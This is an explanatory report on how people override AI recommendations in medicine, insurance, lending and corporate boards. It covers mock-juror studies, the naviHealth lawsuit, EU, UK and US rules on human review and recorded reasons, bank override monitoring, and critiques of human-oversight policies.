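| Gave the unusual dose on the AI's advice | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, going against the AI lowered the doctor's score by 1.22 points, whichever dose the patient received. Giving the unusual dose lowered it by only 0.68 points, so participants cared more about whether the doctor had followed the software than about whether the treatment was standard. The pattern was the same in 2023, but going against the AI lowered the score by only 0.42 points, about a third as much as in 2020. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two online samples may have differed in other ways.

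German malpractice cases rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German physicians. The physicians were more lenient overall, but they too rated a doctor less favorably for giving the unusual dose if the AI had advised against it. Among German laypeople, the AI's support made almost no difference to ratings of the unusual dose.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that a doctor who wants to avoid liability needs a "firm belief" that another treatment is much better before rejecting standard advice. Tobia and colleagues point out that the doctor's chance of being right also matters. A doctor who is extremely confident that the advice will harm the patient should reject it, because the doctor is blamed only if the patient is harmed.

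In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, more than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In one version, an AI system had flagged the abnormality, and 72.9% of mock jurors judged against the radiologist, according to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI correctly found could be worse for radiologists than missing it with no AI at all. Agreeing with the AI protected radiologists, since mock jurors were less likely to find them liable if the AI had missed the abnormality too, according to Penn State.

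AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors became more forgiving when they learned how often the AI was wrong. A hospital could therefore record the system's error rate beside each override.

The same team later compared ways of working with the AI. Nearly 75% of mock jurors faulted a radiologist who had reviewed the scan once, while 53% faulted one who had reviewed it twice and made the same mistake. Visible care seems to reduce blame, so a good written reason might do so too. But such results may not predict what happens in real cases, according to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal. Participants in all these experiments judged short invented stories, and the cancer experiments did not vary whether the doctor recorded a reason. A record could also hurt the doctor by proving that he saw the warning and dismissed it.

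### Pressure to match a prediction

The naviHealth case is about conflict with managers. The company manages nursing-home and rehabilitation care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of America's public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, predicts how long a patient will need to stay by comparing them with six million earlier patients. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT investigated the company in 2023, in articles that appear in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*.

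Internal documents showed that in 2022 the company wanted case managers to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days, and in 2023 it cut this to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. One case manager had 27 patients, and the algorithm predicted a stay of 17 days for one of them. If all 27 had the same prediction, their combined stays could exceed the predicted total by fewer than five days. A single patient with pneumonia could use up those days unless others went home earlier than predicted.

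Former staff said supervisors questioned them when they departed from the prediction and, if they did so repeatedly, asked whether they needed retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay goal, and for filing documents late.

If a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave, one training document told case managers to explain that the prediction came from similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A good override reason answers that question, and a company spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. But a case manager with a 1% target has a strong motive not to be persuaded.

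Good evidence did not always help either. In 2021, staff complained that physician reviewers were ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, although staff had clearly marked them as not ready to leave. A supervisor admitted that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trained its reviewers to read every document.

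UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth used the tool to deny care or gave staff incentives to do so. A spokesperson said the 1% target was one of several measures and did not apply to individual patients. UnitedHealth Group told a court in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that its care coordinators can approve further care but cannot deny it, and that a physician reviews every case that might end in a denial. Under those rules, a coordinator could depart from the prediction more easily than she could enforce it. If the former staff are right, a performance target outweighed the rules in practice.

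### Where the lawsuit stands

No court has decided whether they are right. The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man whose insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, sued UnitedHealth with other patients in November 2023. A judge dismissed several of their claims but let them argue that the insurer had broken its contract, under which clinical staff and physicians were to make the decisions.

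The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, which could show how much the targets mattered. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures along with the algorithm, so the increase can't be attributed to the predictions alone.

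Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to become a class action, and a trial could begin around December 2027. Those dates may slip, because in September the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint and told both sides to propose extensions to other deadlines (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

Reports of the case often say that the algorithm has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, explains that this figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but that only 0.2% of patients appealed. That is two appeals per 1,000 denials, and their outcomes are weak evidence about the other 998, because patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal.

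### Asking for reasons on agreement too

An organisation could remove the imbalance by requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. In the model, the officer's expected loss from following the software would then be pL + k. Because k now applies to both choices, it cancels out, and the threshold falls from 0.64 to 0.60. The rest of the gap comes from blame, and it closes only if the people who judge the officer treat a careless agreement as harshly as a careless override, which would be easier if agreements left a record.

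The main drawback of requiring reasons for agreement too is the time it takes. If each reason took 20 seconds, as in the student experiment, the loan officer would spend another 12 minutes a day explaining her 36 agreements. At two minutes each, she would spend more than an hour. The credit manager would also receive about 200 reasons a week from her instead of 20, and might read the override reasons less carefully as a result.

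Reasons for agreeing can also easily become boilerplate. A reviewer could write "score above cut-off" for every refusal the software recommends, which only repeats the recommendation. Hospital staff told STAT they got similar answers when they asked insurers to explain denials of rehabilitation care. Amanda Ford, who arranges such care at a Massachusetts hospital, said she always got the same "canned response", that the patient could manage with a lower level of care. British companies' reports on how they apply the code's principles also contain boilerplate.

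A less burdensome rule would require reasons only for refusals, the decisions that hurt applicants, whatever the software recommended. When the software recommended refusal, the officer would then bear k for agreeing but not for overriding. With the same blame as before, she would need to be only 56% sure before approving. When it recommended approval, she would still need to be 64% sure before refusing. This rule would suit a bank whose officers turn away too many good applicants. At a bank already losing money on bad loans, it would encourage officers to make more of them, because approving would save them time.

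## What does the law now require when a person overrides an AI system?

As of December 2026, the main European, British and Californian rules on automated decisions do not require people to record why they overrode an AI system. The EU's AI Act has detailed provisions protecting the power to override, but they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Britain's data protection regulator expects organisations to log the reasons for overrides, though its guidance isn't binding. Company directors probably run a greater legal risk by following AI advice blindly than by rejecting it for a reason they can state.

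### The power to override in the EU AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024 and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software that scores people's creditworthiness or screens job applications. If the loan officer worked for a bank in Dublin, her software would be high-risk even though she makes the final decision. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the European Commission has confirmed that having a person in the loop does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

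Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. The company that supplies the system must build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. Overseers must also be able, in any particular situation, to "disregard, override or reverse the output" (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

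Article 26 requires organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). Authority matters because an override button is useless to an employee who is afraid to press it. A bank that forbade its officers to approve anyone the software had refused would plainly fail this requirement. A target like the one former naviHealth staff described is a harder case, because the article contains nothing about targets or discipline and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

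Neither article requires the officer to record a reason. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, under the European Commission's *Article 12*, and deployers must normally keep those logs for at least six months. A log might show that the screen displayed "refuse" and that the officer clicked "approve" eleven minutes later. It would not mention the hospital stay unless somebody had added a box for it. Six months is also short. An employer could delete the log before finding out whether the applicant it hired against the software's advice was any good. (Banks must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.)

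One part of Article 14 puts the extra work on people who agree with the system. When a remote biometric identification system such as face recognition matches somebody, the deployer can't act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Nobody has to confirm a decision to ignore the match. This reverses the one-sided duty in comply or explain, and it makes sense where a false match could do serious harm. But national or EU law can waive the requirement for police, border control and asylum authorities, who are likely to be among the main users.

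### When the Act will apply

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to the Dublin bank from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. The articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, as in lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

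The high-risk duties won't apply to the bank's software if the bank installs it before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design. Older systems meant for public authorities, such as a job centre's profiling system, are exempt only temporarily, and their suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

The July regulation added Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines. Those guidelines could still recommend that deployers keep a log of overrides and the reasons for them.

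The Act also gives people affected by some high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the July postponement doesn't seem to have changed it. But the EU did postpone rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so the electrician probably can't use this right yet. Once he can, it will help him most when the officer has agreed with the software and refused him, because comply or explain produces no written reason in that case.

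### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation can automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

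The GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A German woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans.

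The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe the woman an explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it didn't know how the score worked.

The judgment makes the override rate legally relevant. Suppose an outside supplier calculates the electrician's 14%. If the bank's officers approve one in five applicants whom the software would refuse, the bank can argue that the score merely informs them, but if they approve one in 170, about as often as Polish counsellors changed a profile, a court could well conclude that the score is the decision.

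The court set no threshold, and a low override rate can have an innocent explanation. Officers might read every file carefully and find that the software is nearly always right. But the bank would then want evidence that they had read the files, and a record of overrides alone wouldn't show this. The SCHUFA judgment so gives lenders a reason to keep some record of the cases where officers agreed with the software too, although it doesn't require one.

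### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law on 19 June 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, reports that all the Act's data protection provisions are now in force.

Under the amended law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not spell out what makes involvement meaningful. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling (automated evaluation of a person). Ministers can also make regulations to settle particular cases. An officer who clicks "refuse" on every file the software rejects is surely not meaningfully involved, but one who spends four minutes on each file and nearly always agrees is harder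 to classify.

The Act also made it easier to automate decisions. A British organisation can now do so in most cases if it tells the people affected, lets them comment on and contest the decision, and gives them access to a human. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. If the bank added a question about illness to its application form, the software would have information about hospital stays, but the bank would have less freedom to automate the decision fully.

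The ICO's *Human review* makes the clearest call for override reasons. It advises organisations to log when human reviewers override AI decisions, "including the reasons why". It also advises them to log reviewers' decisions and the considerations behind them. This seems to cover agreement as well as disagreement, so it goes further than comply or explain. Reviewers should also have a manageable caseload, proper training and enough independence to challenge the system.

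None of this is a legal duty in itself. The ICO lists the log under "Ways to meet our expectations". But British data protection law requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, and the ICO warns that human review which isn't meaningful may breach several articles. If the regulator investigated the bank, a log with specific reasons would be some of the best evidence that its officers' review is meaningful. The guidance still has less force than the rule for listed companies, because the FCA can fine a company for failing to disclose a departure.

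The ICO's guidance doesn't assign anyone to read the log. Under the guidance, organisations should report the results of their testing to senior managers and have a way to overturn the decisions of a "rogue" reviewer, but someone would presumably have to read the log to identify such a reviewer.

### California's test

California's regulations on automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses must comply with the main duties from 1 January 2027, according to Loeb & Loeb's *California's ADMT Regulations* (2025). The regulations cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, hiring and housing. A business must notify people before it uses the technology, let them opt out and give them access to information about its use. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote the rules, says these duties apply only when the business decides without human involvement.

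Human involvement has three parts, which Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision

A manager who signs without opening the file fails the second part, and one who needs permission to depart from the software probably fails the third. This is a good definition of someone who can override a system, but it doesn't require a record, so a business could appear to meet the test just by training its staff and telling them to read the files. The test also has the awkward effect of reducing the rights of the people it protects, because once the loan officer reviews files properly, the electrician loses his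 rights to the notice and the opt-out.

Colorado will let people request "meaningful human review" of an adverse outcome where that is commercially reasonable, under a law that the governor signed on 14 May 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives a start date of 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. This review catches careless agreement better than comply or explain does, because it lets the electrician have a refusal reviewed even though nobody had to justify it, but only if he asks.

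### Directors who follow AI advice

Boards use AI too. Under the *business judgment rule*, courts don't hold directors liable for a decision that turned out badly if they acted in good faith, without a conflict of interest and on the basis of adequate information. The details vary by country, and the arguments about how the rule applies to AI are mostly predictions based on older cases about human advisers.

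Boards can take advice, but they must "own" their decisions (Langenbucher, 2024, *AI Judgment Rule(s)*). In a German case, an executive board had raised capital in a way that courts later declared illegal, and its members said they had relied on a lawyer who sat on their supervisory board. The court rejected this defence because directors had to check for themselves that the expert's advice was plausible, even though they weren't lawyers.

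A director can do this with a human expert by asking questions until the reasoning makes sense. Langenbucher argues that an opaque AI system doesn't allow this, and that listing the factors that influenced its output doesn't help enough, because they can look convincing even when the mistake is elsewhere. So AI is neither an ordinary tool, like a spreadsheet, nor an expert. The essay is from 2024, and current models can answer follow-up questions at length. But as Langenbucher notes, a language model can give directors the false impression of a real conversation, and a fluent answer may not reveal what produced the recommendation.

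Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, said in a May 2026 lecture that it is "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI system's recommendation could use Australia's business judgment defence (Bell, 2026, *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*). The defence requires directors to make a conscious decision and hold a rational belief of their own. A separate provision protects directors who rely on advice from staff or experts, but only if they assess it independently, and the expert must be a person. The lecture isn't legally binding, but a chief justice's view is a fair guide to how an Australian court might reason.

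Bell suggests that boards require managers to disclose when they have used AI in a report, how they obtained the information and what they did to verify it. That would give directors a written reason to trust the advice, which comply or explain does not provide.

### Directors who ignore or reject it

Not consulting AI could also become risky for directors. In *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, Helleringer and Möslein (2025) expect an "AI judgment rule", under which a board that decides without AI may no longer count as properly informed. They cite *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a 1985 Delaware case in which directors lost the business judgment rule's protection because they had prepared badly, regardless of the merits of their decision. They argue that directors will find it harder to justify not using AI as it becomes cheaper and more accurate.

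Some of their evidence is thin. They credit data-driven marketing with a 189% rise in sales at Coca-Cola, a figure that is very unlikely to be true of the whole company. They also leave considerable room for intuition. Directors can weigh the cost of more information against its value, and AI is less useful where past data is a poor guide, as in an unprecedented political crisis. They note that when companies hire executives, 70% of the variation in later performance remains unexplained. Bell accepts that directors may benefit from asking whether they should have consulted AI, but thinks a duty to search the whole "universe" of digital information would go too far.

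Fewer lawyers have written about boards rejecting advice they have received. Montagnani and Passador (2026) address this most directly in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, arguing that directors who fail to "document dissent from algorithmic recommendations", or to guard against automation bias, weaken the case for judicial deference. If there is no record of disagreement, a court may suspect that the software has been making the decisions.

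Suppose Calder Pumps were an Australian company and an AI system had advised it to replace Ms Hallam in March 2025. If the directors had simply followed that advice, they might have struggled to show they had exercised any judgement. If they had kept her because the chief executive was leaving and two candidates had turned them down, they would have had a reasoning process to describe. According to an Australian judgment that Bell quotes, the reasoning only has to be arguable, even if it isn't convincing.

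That standard is about as low as the British listing rule's, which allows a company to give a weak reason but not to give none. The directors' incentives, however, are almost the opposite of the loan officer's. She takes on blame by disagreeing with the AI, whereas a record of disagreement protects the directors because it shows they thought about the decision. That protection could weaken if courts come to treat AI advice as the standard that a careful board follows, as mock jurors seem to do when they judge doctors.

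A board could also dissent for show. Montagnani and Passador themselves warn that documentation can replace judgement. A company secretary who knew that courts liked to see dissent could easily record an objection to one recommendation in ten and have the board adopt the other nine without reading them.

### The power, the record and the reader

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Protects the power to override? | Calls for a recorded reason? | Requires anyone to read it? |
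|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes | No | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Indirectly, through the right to human intervention | No | No |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | In force | Indirectly, in the same way | No | No |
| ICO guidance | Current but not binding | Yes | Yes | Not explicitly |
| California's regulations | Main duties from 1 January 2027 | Only for businesses that claim human involvement | No | No |
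| Business judgment rule | In force where a country has adopted it | Yes, for directors | No, but a record helps in court | Only a court, if somebody sues |

The last column has the fewest entries because the law rarely requires anyone to read override reasons. A regulator or a judge might eventually read one, but usually only after a complaint or a lawsuit, by which time the loan officer could have written hundreds more. The AI Act will let equality bodies and similar authorities go through the national regulator to obtain documents that the Act requires, but those documents don't include override reasons. Outside a few specialised areas, such as the credit ratings that banks use to calculate their capital, an organisation that wants somebody to read the reasons has to appoint that person itself.

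## How can a duty to give reasons be kept from becoming a ritual?

The best protection is to check how overrides turned out, as well as the reasons people wrote for them. EU law already requires this of banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. But when the European Central Bank reviewed models for lending to companies and other banks, about a third of the institutions had no framework for monitoring overrides. Even banks that do check results can't tell whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

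### How EU banks must check overrides

A bank must hold more capital against riskier loans. With its supervisor's approval, it can use its own model to sort borrowers into grades, each with an estimated chance of default. Staff may override the model's inputs or the grade it produces. Moving a borrower to a safer grade can reduce the capital the bank must hold, so banks have a motive to allow too many overrides.

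Article 172(3) of the Capital Requirements Regulation tells these banks what to do about it:

1. The bank writes down when staff may override the model and who approves it.
2. It records each override and the people responsible.
3. It analyses how the overridden loans performed.
4. It repeats that analysis for each person who overrode ratings.

More detailed rules from the EU (2022) set out what supervisors must verify. The reason for an override must refer to the grounds in the bank's policy, and managers must take the results into account. Supervisors must also check whether the number of overrides and the reasons for them suggest a weak model. Whoever gives final approval to an override can't be responsible for making the loans, and their pay can't depend on lending. A loan officer in Dublin could propose a better grade for the electrician, but somebody else would have to approve it, so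 these rules are stricter than comply or explain.

Bank regulators use "override" only for changes to the rating, and call a loan that departs from the bank's lending policy an "exception". The officer makes an override if she lowers the 14% because of the hospital stay. Accepting the 14% but lending anyway because the brother has guaranteed the loan is an exception. Supervisors review the bank's analysis of both, so disagreements about the prediction aren't confused with disagreements about the cut-off.

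The European Banking Authority, which writes common standards for supervisors, goes further in its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017), where PD is the probability of default and LGD is the loss if it happens. Under the guidelines, a bank should set a maximum override rate for each model, improve any model that staff override often, and compare how well the model predicts defaults before and after the overrides.

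Suppose officers override a model and move 100 borrowers from a grade with a 14% expected default rate to one with an 8% rate. If about eight default, the officers were right, and if about 14 default, the model was right. If 11 default, the officers were right that these borrowers were safer but overestimated how much safer. A bank that put a question to the EBA described an in-between result like this.

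Analyzing each officer individually requires many loans. An officer with no special knowledge who lowered the estimated default risk of 50 borrowers from 14% to 8% would still see four or fewer defaults about 15% of the time, and so look like an excellent judge. With 100 borrowers, the chance of seeing eight or fewer defaults falls to about 5%. Even then, a bank with 60 such officers should expect about three to look good by luck.

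### What the ECB found

The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models*, published in April 2021, gives figures on overrides from 76 investigations at 48 large banks. The models covered loans to companies, specialised lending and loans to other financial institutions.

| Weakness | Share of institutions |
|---|---|
| No dedicated framework for monitoring overrides | 35% |
| No maximum acceptable rate of overrides | 53% |
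| No monitoring of the model's performance before and after overrides | 32% |

These are poor results for a legal duty, though some of the failures are excusable. Few of these borrowers default, so a bank might wait a decade for enough defaults to compare. The EU also adopted its more detailed rules only after the review. The figures don't cover ordinary personal loans, where defaults are common enough to make the analysis much easier.

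The ECB checked whether banks monitored their overrides, which doesn't show whether monitoring improved them. But the ECB could do more about the failures it found than the FRC can about a company's weak explanation. According to the ECB (2021), the whole review, most of which covered other matters, produced over 5,000 findings, and the ECB issued binding orders for banks to correct them by set deadlines.

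### Why the override rate is a poor measure

A duty to give reasons should not be judged only by how many overrides it prevents, because some of those overrides may have been right. In the earlier example, software made 200 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and staff who were right in 40 of their 100 overrides raised the total to 220. If the organisation then started asking for reasons and overrides fell by half, the new total would depend on how many of the remaining overrides were right.

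| | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Before the duty | 100 | 40 | 60 | 220 |
| After, if staff mostly drop bad overrides | 50 | 35 | 15 | 180 |
| After, if staff drop overrides at random | 50 | 20 | 30 | 210 |

The override rate is the same in the last two rows, but staff remove 20 of the software's mistakes in the second-to-last row and add 10 in the last. Override precision in the last row is still 40%, so the duty has reduced the harm only by making people override less. A ban on overrides would have worked better.

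If the staff had been right in 60 of their 100 overrides, they would have started with 180 mistakes, and dropping half of those overrides at random would have raised the total to 190. In general, if a share q of n overrides is right, the overrides change the number of mistakes by n(1 − 2q), so dropping some at random reduces mistakes only if q is below one half.

Precision can also be misleading. Someone who makes only five overrides, all correct, has perfect precision but leaves 195 of the 200 mistakes uncorrected.

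The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad, but in lending they aren't. A 10% cut-off implies that one default costs the bank as much as it earns on nine good loans. If the officer approves 100 applicants whom the software would refuse and 80 repay, she is right 80% of the time, yet overall the bank loses as much as it would earn on 100 good loans.

An average can also hide who gains and who loses. *Man and machine* describes 2024 research by Stevenson and Doleac on sentencing, which found that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm. Black offenders tended to receive longer sentences. A bank that breaks down overrides by officer should therefore also break them down by applicant group.

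### The outcomes nobody sees

Overrides can be judged by their results only if someone eventually learns whether the override was right, and nobody learns this when a defendant is jailed or an applicant is refused. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases ever get an outcome (a "label").

| Software | Officer | What the bank learns |
|---|---|---|
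| Refuse | Refuse | Nothing |
| Refuse | Approve | Whether the applicant repaid |
| Approve | Approve | Whether the applicant repaid |
| Approve | Refuse | Nothing |

The bank can check overrides that favour the applicant but not those that go against them. Suppose the officer makes 50 of each. Five of the loans she granted go bad, and all five appear on her record. If the software gave the 50 people she turned away a 4% risk, about 48 would have repaid, but none of those refusals will count against her. Checking results could therefore push her towards refusal, much as fear of blame pushed Kentucky's judges towards money bail.

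Under the EBA guidelines, banks should likewise limit how far staff can lower a risk estimate, but not how far they can raise one. This asymmetry makes sense in rules meant to keep banks solvent, but a court or welfare office that copied it would build in a bias against the people it judges.

A bank can recover some of the missing information if applications reach its officers at random. Suppose two officers each see 100 applicants. The stricter one approves 70, of whom three default, and the lenient one approves 80, of whom four default. The ten extra loans produce one extra default, a rate of 10%, which equals the cut-off. In practice the bank would need hundreds of extra loans, and it would have to assume that the lenient officer judges risk as well as the strict one.

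The bank could also lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. This gives the clearest answer, but it costs money, and a court could hardly release dangerous defendants as an experiment.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) suggests a method that takes less work: training the model on experts' decisions as well as recorded outcomes. If experienced officers nearly always refuse a certain kind of application, the model can treat their agreement as evidence. In simulations with missing outcomes, this method did best in every case except the one where it was expected to fail. It would be risky on its own, though, because officers can also agree because they share a prejudice.

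### Codes or sentences

The EBA wants banks to give staff a list of possible reasons wherever they can. A manager can then count the reasons chosen, compare officers and notice, for example, that "temporary illness" has appeared thirty times this year. Choosing from a list also takes only seconds. But it makes it easy to pick whatever is nearest, as doctors in Medina seem to have done with "Will Monitor as Recommended", and the list won't include reasons that nobody foresaw.

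American credit law requires lenders to notify refused applicants of the reasons, and official guidance offers examples such as "length of employment". According to O'Shaughnessy, one lender's officer thought this duty made developers ask whether they would be comfortable telling the world what their model relied on. But other analysts thought the notices rarely helped consumers do anything.

Free text worked in the antibiotic trial, but the trial didn't compare it with a list. A sensible compromise would be for the loan officer to give one code and one sentence. The code would show whether she disputes the prediction or the cut-off, and the sentence would give a fact that someone can check, such as "in hospital March to June 2024, discharge letter attached".

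### A reader who can act

Someone has to read the reasons and have the power to act on them. O'Shaughnessy describes a similar idea, "effective challenge", in the US Federal Reserve's guidance on models. A model's critics should be independent, technically competent and influential enough to get changes made.

The loan officer writes about 20 override reasons a week. If ten officers did the same, and the credit manager spent two minutes on each reason, reading them would take nearly seven hours. That is feasible, but it would fill most of a working day, so the manager would probably start to skim. It would be better to read a random sample carefully.

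The reader should also judge a reason before finding out whether the loan went bad, so that a sound decision with an unlucky result doesn't look careless.

Staff won't necessarily become timid if someone reads their reasons. The child-protection workers whom De-Arteaga and colleagues studied in Pittsburgh resisted wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval. But approval in advance is slow, and it gives the final decision to someone who hasn't met the family or the applicant.

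### Sampling agreements

The bank could pick one in fifty of the loan officer's 8,100 agreements a year at random, without warning, and ask her to explain her decision before it becomes final, rather than asking her to explain every agreement. That would be 162 explanations a year, or three or four a week.

This is enough to find serious carelessness. If she had missed an obvious problem in 5% of the files where she agreed, the sample would contain about eight such files. A sample of 20 files would contain none about 36% of the time.

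In the threshold model, sampling agreements hardly changes the effort of agreeing, so overriding still takes more effort because it requires a written reason. Sampling would mainly affect blame, because a decision-maker could now get into trouble for careless agreement too. The argument for sampling rests more on this kind of calculation than on trials.

The bank could also plant a few invented applications with recommendations it knows to be wrong. The technical fault in Pittsburgh amounted to an accidental test of this kind. With planted files, the bank wouldn't have to wait years for loans to go bad to learn whether officers catch errors. The officers would need to know that the bank does this, and no real applicant should be involved.

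### Deciding before seeing the advice

If the officer records her own view before the software's answer appears, she can't simply adopt its answer. The bank can also see whether she changed her mind after seeing it. Without that record, an officer who would have approved but changes her mind on seeing "refuse" looks the same as one who never opened the file.

The clinicians in the seven diagnostic studies worked in this order, which let the researchers calculate override precision. The drawback is that people may become attached to their first answer. *Man and machine* cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. They must have already agreed with the algorithm in some of the other 93%, so this doesn't prove that they were stubborn. But stubbornness causes errors when the software is better than its users.

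Deciding twice also takes longer. A bank could require a second decision only on the same random sample of files and get most of the information for a small part of the extra time.

### Time to write

An officer who has to clear 40 files a day has less time for the next file each time she overrides a recommendation. If checking the facts and writing a reason takes five minutes, four overrides take 20 minutes, slightly less than she would spend on two files. The bank could lower her target to 38 on such a day, which would reduce her output by about 5% and remove most of her motive to agree with the AI just to save time.

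The evidence for this is indirect. Polish counsellors had about five minutes per interview and almost never overrode the software, and the students who wrote better-judged responses to AI suggestions also spent longer on them. Neither case isolates the effect of time.

### Telling the system's makers

Override reasons can improve the software as well as the people who use it. In its question to the EBA, the bank pointed out that a new model can include information staff had repeatedly used to override the old one, which makes some overrides unnecessary. If staff cited hospital stays as the reason for thirty overrides in a year, that would justify testing a question about illness on the application form.

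Retraining the software on officers' decisions without their reasons can make its recommendations worse. Suppose officers approve applicants with four missed payments only if they have a good explanation, and nearly all of these borrowers repay. If developers retrain the model on those loans and leave out the explanations, it may treat missed payments as harmless and start to recommend loans to people who have no explanation. Developers can use the written reasons to see what made the approved borrowers different.

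Developers shouldn't accept a reason just because it is popular. Officers may agree, wrongly, that applicants from one part of town are unreliable. For the hospital stays, at the software's estimated default rate of 14%, about four of 30 loans would default. Only one default would be encouraging, but luck alone would produce a result at least that good about 6% of the time, so the bank should wait for more cases before it changes the model.

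### Software that reads the reasons

A language model could read all 900 of the officer's reasons, group similar ones and flag those that would fit any applicant. It could also check whether the discharge letter is in the file and whether its dates match the missed payments. No credit manager has time to do that for every override.

Officers may write their reasons to satisfy the software that checks them, and a tool that rewards specific, fluent wording would mostly measure who has the better writing assistant. A tool that wrongly flags good reasons would also make disagreeing with a recommendation harder. It is therefore safer to use such tools to check facts and suggest which reasons a person should read, and to have a person also read a random sample of the reasons the tool did not flag. If a model rejects an officer's reason, she should be able to appeal to a human. Otherwise the bank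 would be letting a second system overrule her judgement about the first.

### When oversight makes a bad system look safe

All these improvements assume that the organisation should be using the software. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight they depend on. According to Green, people's judgements about when to depart from an algorithm are "typically incorrect", and their discretion can add new bias and inconsistency.

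Green's larger objection is that these policies make faulty systems acceptable. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can promise that a human will have the final say. The public feels safer, and when something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who failed to step in. Lima and colleagues similarly worry that explanations of AI decisions can give the people affected a false sense of control and make them convenient scapegoats.

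A log of override reasons could serve the same purpose. Poland's justification box was quite a strong safeguard on paper, but the ministry used the profiling system for about five years despite its basic flaws.

Green may be too pessimistic about people. The workers in Pittsburgh did notice bad scores, and some bail judges beat the algorithm. Evidence from real courts is also fairly weak. *Man and machine* mentions a review of 22 observational studies, more than half of which had a serious risk of bias. But the objection holds as long as an agency can promise human oversight without testing whether it works, even if people sometimes succeed.

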